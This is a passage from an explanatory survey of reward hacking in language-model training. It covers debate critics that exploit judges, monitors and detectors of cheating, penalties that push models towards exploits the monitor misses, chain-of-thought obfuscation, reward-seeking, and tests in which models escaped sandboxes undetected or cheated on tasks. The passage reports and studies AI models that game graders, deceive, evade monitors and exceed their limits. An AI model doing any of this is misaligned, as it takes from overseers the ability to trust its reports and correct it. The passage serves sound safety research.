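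The evidence has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated answers to one problem as independent. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This slower training may have postponed some of the exploitation. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

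The critic found real faults, such as skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did later. In some runs, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack them because that earned more reward.

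In another experiment, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training with the judge's reward taught it to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy became similar to an ordinary solver's, with or without a critic. Prompting is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive through training might not stop as easily.

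### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it had to rely more on the debate. They compared versions with no critic, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the solver's rebuttal.

The judge stayed reliable longest with the rebuttal and shortest without a critic, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the policy trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help under the normal judge, whose reliability was already stable.

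The debates were often poor. Under the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The solver's rebuttal also used capitals and included accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details when the debate included a rebuttal.

A dishonest critic is not necessarily a failure in this kind of training. Kenton and colleagues explain in their commentary that developers would keep only the solver's first answer. The critic is there to make the solver's reward accurate, and they compare it to a lawyer who argues one side of a case regardless of the truth. A false accusation matters if the judge believes it, because the solver then loses reward for a correct solution.

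### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long critiques. It also had the advantage of reading the solution before writing its attack, while the solver had to anticipate every possible objection.

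Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalizing critiques longer than a set limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, though the critic became more aggressive at 150 and sometimes dominated. A limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that, with current models, debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

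Adding a critic therefore leaves the judge's blind spots in place. Training rewards the policy for exposing some of them in one role and for exploiting others when it switches roles. The outcome depends on whether the judge's weaknesses favour exposure or exploitation.

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues had less favourable results. According to Kenton and colleagues, it used a similar design, with a Qwen3 policy, mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, so exploitation of the judge worsened during training, although the solver's accuracy still improved.

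These two findings are compatible because the solver learns from the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. For example, if the critic's attacks lower those rates from 80% and 40% to 30% and 5%, the judge rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones.

Wells and colleagues used a policy that could already solve most of its problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the easy problems made this limit necessary, and they used harder problems that left more room to improve. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference kept the judge at Google DeepMind more reliable.

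### Whether the critic has to be trained

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Training the critic takes extra compute and gives the policy another way to exploit the judge.

The research group Arcadia Alignment obtained a different result with best-of-N sampling. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. From these scores, the researchers could calculate the effect of letting the solver, the critic or both choose their best text from more attempts, without training either.

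On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one barely changed accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem, though noise could have hidden a small benefit.

The contrast with Google DeepMind's result may come from the strength of the optimization. For each problem, best-of-N sampling picks among answers the model already writes. During reinforcement learning, the model can discover a trick that works on thousands of problems, such as impersonating the judge, and learn to use it habitually. A fixed critic may handle the solver's existing mistakes but not tricks it learns later. This explanation is untested, because no experiment has compared fixed and trained critics under both methods with the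 same models.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler changes to the judge's task, and neither prevented exploitation. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### When a critique improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's verdicts without training a policy. A strong model solved a problem, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same developer then judged the solution. The researchers compared this setup with a judge that saw only the answer and with one that also read the solver's defence of it.

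They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly, even if most answers are right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account by the same researchers, adds mathematics to the original programming and logic problems:

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Answer only | With defence | With debate |
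|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
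| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The researchers count debate as a success in five of the eight pairings because they compare it with the solver's one-sided defence. Compared with the judge that sees only the answer, which is closer to an ordinary training judge, debate helps clearly in three pairings and a little in a fourth. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the one-sided defence made the judge worse, and debate only reversed that effect.

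Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three original pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points compared with the defence, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The critic was better at checking answers than at solving problems in every pairing, including those that failed, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

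In the pairings where debate failed, the judges also did their own derivations less often when there was a critic. In the samples of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model had done its own derivation in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate still did their own derivations in at least 91% of cases.

Two programming examples in *When does debate help a weak judge?* illustrate the difference. One problem asked for a tree (a branching network of points) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The solver's program used too weak a test for whether such a tree exists. The judge accepted the program after retracing the sample cases. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1, so a three-point tree can't have a total of 3. The judge checked this with its own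 calculation and rejected the program.

In the other example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that described a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence, without ever comparing it with the program.

Even where debate works, the judge may rely on the critic more than it appears to. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's true-positive rate was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic probably erred on harder cases, so reliance explains only part of the drop. Still, a judge that relies on the critic replaces its own blind spots with the critic's. Elasky and colleagues also warn that a critic and judge from the same model family may miss the same errors, and they tested no pairs from different families.

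They found no benefit from rebuttals, since nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Rebuttals did help the weakened Gemini judge, but there the players were learning to persuade the judge, and the rebuttal let the solver answer a critic that had learned to bluff.

### A theorem about debate between similar models

A critic may add nothing if it is the same model as the solver. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, debate between two models with the same training data can't reach a better answer than one model optimizing its answer with its own feedback.

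The theorem represents answers as points in a space with many dimensions. Each model can produce only answers that lie in its own subspace, a smaller flat region like a plane in three-dimensional space. One direction in the space represents what makes an answer good. The closer a model's subspace comes to that direction, the better its best answer.

Young measures the overlap between two subspaces by their principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle comes from the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen. The subspaces are identical if every angle is 0° and do not overlap if every angle is 90°.

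A second model is useful only if its extra directions help to make answers better. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η be the length of the part of the "good answer" direction that only the second model adds. Debate then improves the score by

advantage = √(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8, the advantage is about 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. For small differences in knowledge, doubling η roughly quadruples the advantage, but the advantage remains tiny. If the subspaces are identical, both η and the advantage are 0.

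In one of Young's examples, the space has three dimensions, one for each kind of knowledge. Model A has the first two kinds, and model B has the first and third. A good answer needs the second and third equally. Each model can score only 0.71 alone, but together they can score 1. Strong competition can prevent this, because each model may gain more by arguing for its own position than by contributing to a joint answer.

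The theorem is compatible with the result from Google DeepMind, even though the solver and critic there shared weights as well as training data. It compares what models could achieve when the judge scores every answer perfectly and the players have learned the best possible strategies. A perfect judge has no blind spots to exploit, and a single model trained on its scores already reaches the best answer it can represent.

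Kenton and colleagues studied what happens when the reward is flawed. Their policy reached an accuracy of 0.773 when it trained on true answers, so it could do better than the judge's reward allowed. The critic only had to point out mistakes that the judge had missed, which required no knowledge that the solver lacked, and its reward gave it a reason to look for them. Debate never exceeded the 0.773 that the policy reached with true rewards, as one would expect from the theorem.

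The theorem also idealizes by assuming that models trained on the same data share the same subspace. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 models on one text collection, but the models developed noticeably different errors, perhaps partly because each saw a different sample of the text. The assumption is more likely to hold for two copies with identical weights.

Still, as the theorem suggests, a critic with the policy's weights can't correct a false belief that it shares with the policy, just as a judge that commits to its own answer first can't. The critic might attack the false answer anyway to earn reward, but it would attack a true answer in the same way. It should therefore help most with mistakes that the policy can recognize when it looks for them, such as a skipped case or an arithmetic slip. The debate training at Google DeepMind used only mathematics, where the policy can find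 many of its own mistakes by recalculating, so it doesn't show how well a critic would handle false beliefs.

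## Whether exploitation can be detected, and whether detectors survive being trained against

A critic changes what the judge reads before it scores an answer. A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and look for signs that the policy is exploiting it. This is fairly easy when the correct answers are known, because the developer can run a hidden audit of accuracy like Zhou's or measure exposure before training. Without known answers, the developer has to find other evidence, as the agent did when it searched training records for planted rubric biases.

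A monitor is a system for detecting misbehaviour in a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity. The simplest kind is another language model that reads the output. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this kind on programming tasks where an agent could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files. The language model detected unambiguous cheating very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

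An edited test file is an obvious sign of cheating, but a fluent solution with a wrong sum contains no such sign. A second model may accept that solution for the same reason the judge did. Several newer methods therefore look for evidence other than a second model's verdict.

### Changing an answer and watching the score

A stress test makes a controlled change to an answer and compares the judge's scores before and after. If the score rises when only the formatting changes, the judge is rewarding formatting. If the score stays the same when the content gets worse, the judge is ignoring content. The earlier experiments that added headings to factual answers, or deleted the main recommendation from medical ones, were stress tests of this kind.

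*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) turned the idea into a general detector and added a check that each edit changed only what it was supposed to change. The researchers compared the detector's verdicts with human labels on 1,200 cases from four language tasks and two judges. About three quarters of the cases it flagged were real exploitation (74.2% precision), and it flagged 78.6% of the real cases (its recall). Warning signs appeared before answer quality declined.

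Precision depends on how common exploitation is. If 300 of 1,000 answers exploit the judge, a test with these rates catches 236 of them and wrongly flags 82 of the other 700, or about 12%. If only 30 answers exploit the judge, the same test catches about 24 and wrongly flags about 114, so roughly five of every six alarms are false. Early in training, when exploitation is rare, a rise in alarms is therefore more informative than any single alarm.

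A stress test needs no answer key and no access to the judge's weights. But someone has to choose which features to change, and Akter and colleagues found that the edits had to be redesigned for each domain. The test also misses errors in content that don't depend on format. For example, changing the layout would not have exposed the mistake when Wang's policy added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

Correcting 31 to 41 might expose the error, if the judge then gave a higher score. But if the judge and the policy share the false belief, the correction would lower the score. The judge would appear to respond to content, as it should, and only someone who knew the answer would notice that the score had moved in the wrong direction. Stress tests can therefore reveal that a judge relies on style, whatever the origin of that reliance, but not that it shares the policy's false beliefs. If a related model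 writes or checks the edits, it could make the problem worse by failing to detect that an edit changed the meaning.

### How little reasoning earns the reward

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A model that has found a shortcut may still write a normal-looking derivation, so a monitor that reads the text finds nothing wrong. In one example in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the problem's ID number revealed the answer, and the model used the ID without mentioning it.

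The study proposes a test called TRACE, which ignores what the reasoning says. The tester cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and records the reward. An honest solution usually needs most of its reasoning before it earns much, whereas a shortcut earns the reward almost at once. The area under the curve of reward against length summarizes the difference, as in this hypothetical example:

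| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

In mathematics, TRACE detected hidden shortcuts over 65% better than the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model. In programming, it did over 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter monitor. It also found loopholes the researchers had not known about.

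The test can still be useful with a bad judge, even though it uses the same reward as the training. If a judge accepts most guesses, the policy earns reward after very little reasoning, and the large area under the reward curve reveals the judge's leniency. The test is weaker when the exploit requires long reasoning. A long derivation that ends in a plausible wrong answer may earn nothing until it is nearly complete, so its curve resembles that of an honest solution. The test can also mistake an honest solution for an exploit when the question is easy, because a model that already knows the answer needs no reasoning to earn the reward.

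*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) tests for shortcuts without using the judge, by comparing each early answer with the model's own final answer. A model that settles on its final answer at the start may have got it from a shortcut. The judge's blind spots can't affect this comparison, which needs no scores, labelled examples or access to the weights. The method separated honest reasoning from shortcuts well, but only on 50 grade-school problems. The researchers also supplied the shortcut themselves by putting the answer in the prompt, and the model had not been trained to exploit anything.

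Neither test helps with errors that the policy and the judge share. If the policy reaches a wrong answer through the same error that leads the judge to reward it, the policy has taken no shortcut. Its reasoning may be long, free of deception, and necessary to reach the answer.

### Reading the judge's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers can probe the policy or the judge. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) probed the judge, a reward model with frozen weights. They thought its activations might differ between good and exploitative answers even when its score didn't reflect the difference.

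They trained two models against each other. A policy called the Hacker earned the reward model's score plus a bonus for getting past the probe, which they call the Auditor. The Auditor learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people had preferred. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers were probably good, so the researchers selected the suspicious ones:

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

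The excess reward is how far the Hacker's answer scores above the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. Alignment measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's answer 5, so that the excess reward is 1. An alignment of 0.9 then gives a suspicion of only 0.1, because the answer looks like an even better version of the preferred one, while an alignment of 0.2 gives a suspicion of 0.8.

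The researchers then took 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model scored them almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the genuine answers 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. Some of this separation may reflect differences in writing style, because the genuine answers came from the preference data and the exploits from the Hacker.

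A probe needs access to the network and examples of exploitation, and it may miss other kinds of exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75–0.77 on each other's task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores for transfer between either of these tasks and cheating on programming tests were only 0.55–0.62.

This probe takes its input from the judge's own network, so it misses some of what the judge misses. It can recover a distinction that the score discards, but only if the network represents it. Beigi and colleagues also warn that the probe may miss faults in the preference data. If raters preferred flattery, flattering answers would be among the examples of genuine quality unless the outside checks removed them.

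Other detectors use gradients, the changes that training on an answer would make to the model's weights. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find shortcuts that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

### Why a penalty favours what the monitor misses

A developer with a working monitor will want to use it to stop the exploitation, most obviously by lowering the reward of every answer it flags. The monitor then becomes part of the judge, and training rewards the model for exploitation that the monitor misses.

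The way GRPO calculates advantages makes this worse. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a hard question. One is correct, four exploit the judge in a way the monitor detects, one exploits it in a way the monitor misses, and ten fail. Without a monitor, the correct answer and the five exploits each earn 1 and have an advantage of about +1.3. If a penalty cuts the reward for the four detected exploits to 0, only the correct answer and the undetected exploit still earn 1, and each now has an advantage of about +2.6, so the penalty has doubled the push towards the undetected exploit.

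The penalty has also doubled the push towards the correct answer, which is why penalties often work. The result depends on whether the policy produces correct answers or undetected exploits more often, and which it improves at faster. On a question the policy can't solve, the undetected exploit may be the only answer with a positive advantage.

If a monitor misses exploits at random, every exploit runs the same risk of being caught, and a large enough penalty makes exploiting not worthwhile on average. But if the monitor always misses one kind of exploit, increasing the penalty doesn't reduce the reward for that kind.

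### Penalizing visible reasoning

Cheating can be easier to detect in reasoning models because they sometimes say outright that they intend to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read its chain of thought. This caught far more cheating than reading only the model's actions and outputs.

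Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a modest amount of training, the model became more capable and cheated less. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat. This is obfuscation, meaning misbehaviour that continues in a form the monitor does not recognize. Because the penalty depended on the stated reasoning and the task reward depended on the result, the model could increase its total reward by changing only the reasoning. Baker and colleagues recommend against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though it could remove some misbehaviour.

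### Penalizing flagged answers or discarding them

A developer can also discard flagged answers, so that they don't change the probability of any answer. In the example above, this leaves 12 answers, and the undetected exploit has an advantage of about +2.2. Discarding therefore also favours undetected exploits, though slightly less than the penalty does.

A benchmark of training interventions compared penalizing the answers a monitor flags with discarding them. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests with its own. Without any intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps and by the end of training cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems. With a perfect monitor, penalizing flagged answers reduced the rate to about 0%, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. Under both interventions, the model learned to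 program at least as well as one trained without the loophole.

The difference between the penalty and discarding was larger with real monitors, which make mistakes. When the monitor was a probe of the policy's activations, one run with discarding learned to cheat, but no run with a penalty did. When the monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, two of three runs with discarding learned to cheat, while the penalty still gave some protection. However, the penalty punished innocent answers more. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty.

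The researchers suggest two reasons why discarding did worse. It removes the cheating answers but leaves related behaviour untouched, such as replacing the tests while also giving a correct solution, and this can lead back to cheating. It also shrinks the batch, so the few exploits the monitor misses have more influence on each update.

Penalties also failed to prevent cheating. In one run, the monitor caught 90% of the cheating. A cheating answer earned 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, while an honest failure earned 0.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than failing honestly, and the policy learned to cheat. The penalty was 3 points, and a penalty above about 3.3 would have made cheating worse than failing honestly. The misses in this run were random, because the researchers created them by randomly reversing some of a perfect monitor's verdicts.

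In runs where the policy learned to cheat, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, and some answers became harder to judge. This suggests that the policy was learning to avoid the monitor, but there were too few runs to be sure.

### Training the detector against evasion first

Beigi and colleagues also used their Auditor in the reward, but only after training it against a Hacker that tried to evade it. They then froze it and multiplied the reward by its verdict:

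new reward = reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

When γ is 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The retrained reward model learned from the Hacker's exploits but worked without the Auditor.

| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Reward with Auditor |
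|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor helped more than retraining did and barely reduced the policy's usefulness, so a detector can survive some training pressure. But cheating on the programming tests still rose to nearly five times its starting rate. GPT-4 classified the cheating, so the figures omit any form it didn't recognize. The experiments covered three known kinds of exploit, and the Hacker had practised each one before the Auditor was added to the reward.

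### Confining what the policy learns from flagged answers

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that uses a monitor without changing the reward. GRAFT freezes the model's original weights and adds two sets of new neurons, one meant to hold the wanted behaviour and the other the unwanted behaviour. Both sets are active while the policy writes its answers. An answer that the monitor doesn't flag updates both sets, while a flagged answer updates only the second, at double strength. After training, the developers delete the second set.

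A detected exploit still earns the policy full reward, so switching to an undetected one would not increase its reward. The policy learns to cheat during training, but mostly in neurons that the developers then remove. The method also trains the other neurons separately, for example on a similar task that offers no way to cheat, so that they still work on their own.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier. Qwen3-8B returned both a solution and the program that tested it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number counts once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected every case of an always-passing test but no cases of the other two cheats.

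With a penalty, the model stopped writing empty tests and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference, as one would expect when the monitor misses this kind of cheating. The monitor detected no cheating, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that the model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model wrote empty tests in up to 38% of its answers during training, and the undetected kinds of cheating never became common. Deleting the second set of neurons reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the game with no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When every answer updated both sets, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after one set was deleted, so most of the improvement came from updating the sets separately.

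The researchers repeated the comparison with a very small model in six artificial tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions and received extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected every such word except "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Discarding flagged answers also left high rates of undetected cheating across the six tasks, and GRAFT had the lowest rates.

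It is less clear why GRAFT reduces undetected cheating. In the arithmetic game, the detected exploit already earned the full reward, so there was little pressure on the model to find another. Elsewhere, the model produced undetected exploits throughout training, and training on them updated both sets of neurons. The second set may already have made these exploits likely, leaving less for the first set to learn, or it may have absorbed most of the update. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence for either explanation.

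The researchers tested the method only with monitors that followed simple rules, not language models, and chose tasks in which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The model sometimes learned the task less well than it did with a penalty, because some useful learning ended up in the deleted neurons. In some tasks, the model cheated so consistently during training that it produced no honest answers to learn from.

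False alarms could cause further losses, because a good answer flagged by mistake trains only the part of the model that developers delete. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* notes that two earlier studies of this technique varied how many bad examples the monitor missed, but not how many good ones it flagged.

GRAFT also requires the exploits that the monitor misses to be somewhat similar to those it catches. If the monitor has the same origin as the judge and accepts the same plausible mistakes, it may flag none of them. The second set then never specializes in those mistakes, and deleting it is unlikely to remove them.

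### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

In the cases so far, the policy needed no concept of a judge or a monitor, because training reinforced whatever passed them. A more capable model may work out what a grader rewards and act accordingly, even in situations where it has never received a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

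Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour will earn reward.

The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of the model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain programming style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

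grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate of the style when the other authority favours it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Comparing the two copies matters because a model that merely wrote more about a style after reading about it would do so in both.

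The measure was applied to several stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. The measure also detected a known difference between two versions of gpt-oss-120b. The version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

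The most important result concerns honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended much more on what it believed graders reward than it had early on. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, had a similar result.

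A detector is also a grader that the model may try to satisfy, which weakens the evidence even from detectors that were never part of the reward. A policy that cheats from habit will probably cheat in a test too, but a reward-seeker may behave honestly there because it believes honesty scores well, and behave differently where it expects no check or a different one. Penalizing the cheating a detector catches could then change what the model believes graders reward without changing its willingness to act on those beliefs. The experiments establish that behavior depends on these beliefs in checkpoints from one run, before any safety training, but they don't measure how strong this dependence is in released models.

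### Whether newer models are harder to monitor

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

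One property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. This affects both kinds of reasoning monitor described earlier. A monitor that reads the text has less to read. A test of reasoning effort can no longer assume that an honest solution takes many steps, because an honest model may also earn the reward almost immediately.

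Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

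These tests measured what models can do when instructed, using a pre-release version with its safeguards off. They don't show that training against a judge produces the same behaviour spontaneously. But such training can only reinforce what a policy is able to do, and models are getting better at acting without leaving signs for a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

### What a lower rate of detected cheating can show

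Some new models cheat much less in tests. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of test results. For its reward-hacking benchmark, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

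| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models in the table are uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to developers.

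Other tests gave less favourable results. In July 2026, AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when asked, so a model's own account is a poor detector. This is compatible with the more favourable result because the models and tasks differed, and a hard security challenge may lead to more cheating than routine office work. That month, many OpenAI agents working together also broke into the company Hugging Face, the kind of event that a benchmark of 25 scenarios can hardly represent.

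Leaving false alarms aside, the rate that a test reports is

detected rate = true rate × share of cheating that the test detects

Suppose that an older model cheats in 25% of runs and the test detects 80% of those runs, so the reported rate is 20%. If a newer model has a reported rate of 5%, it could be cheating in about 6% of runs with the test still detecting 80% of them, or it could still be cheating in 25% of runs with the test detecting only a fifth of them. The penalty in the arithmetic game produced an extreme case of the second possibility, with a detected rate of zero and a true rate of about 26%.

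Real improvement is probably a large part of the explanation for the models in the table. Deleting a colleague's file leaves a trace that is hard to miss, and the models' developers never trained them against Gray Swan's detector, though they may have used similar ones. If those detectors miss the same exploits as Gray Swan's, the benchmark would also miss the exploits that survived training, just as answers that exploit one judge often get past another.

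A developer could measure the second factor directly by planting known exploits among a new model's answers, written in that model's style, and counting how many the detector finds. The developer has to repeat this for each generation of models, because recall measured on older answers may no longer hold, and the test covers only the kinds of exploit that someone thought to plant. Reward-seeking needs a different control, such as comparing copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about what the test rewards. If both copies rarely cheat, the low rate is better evidence of how the model will behave when it doesn't expect a test.
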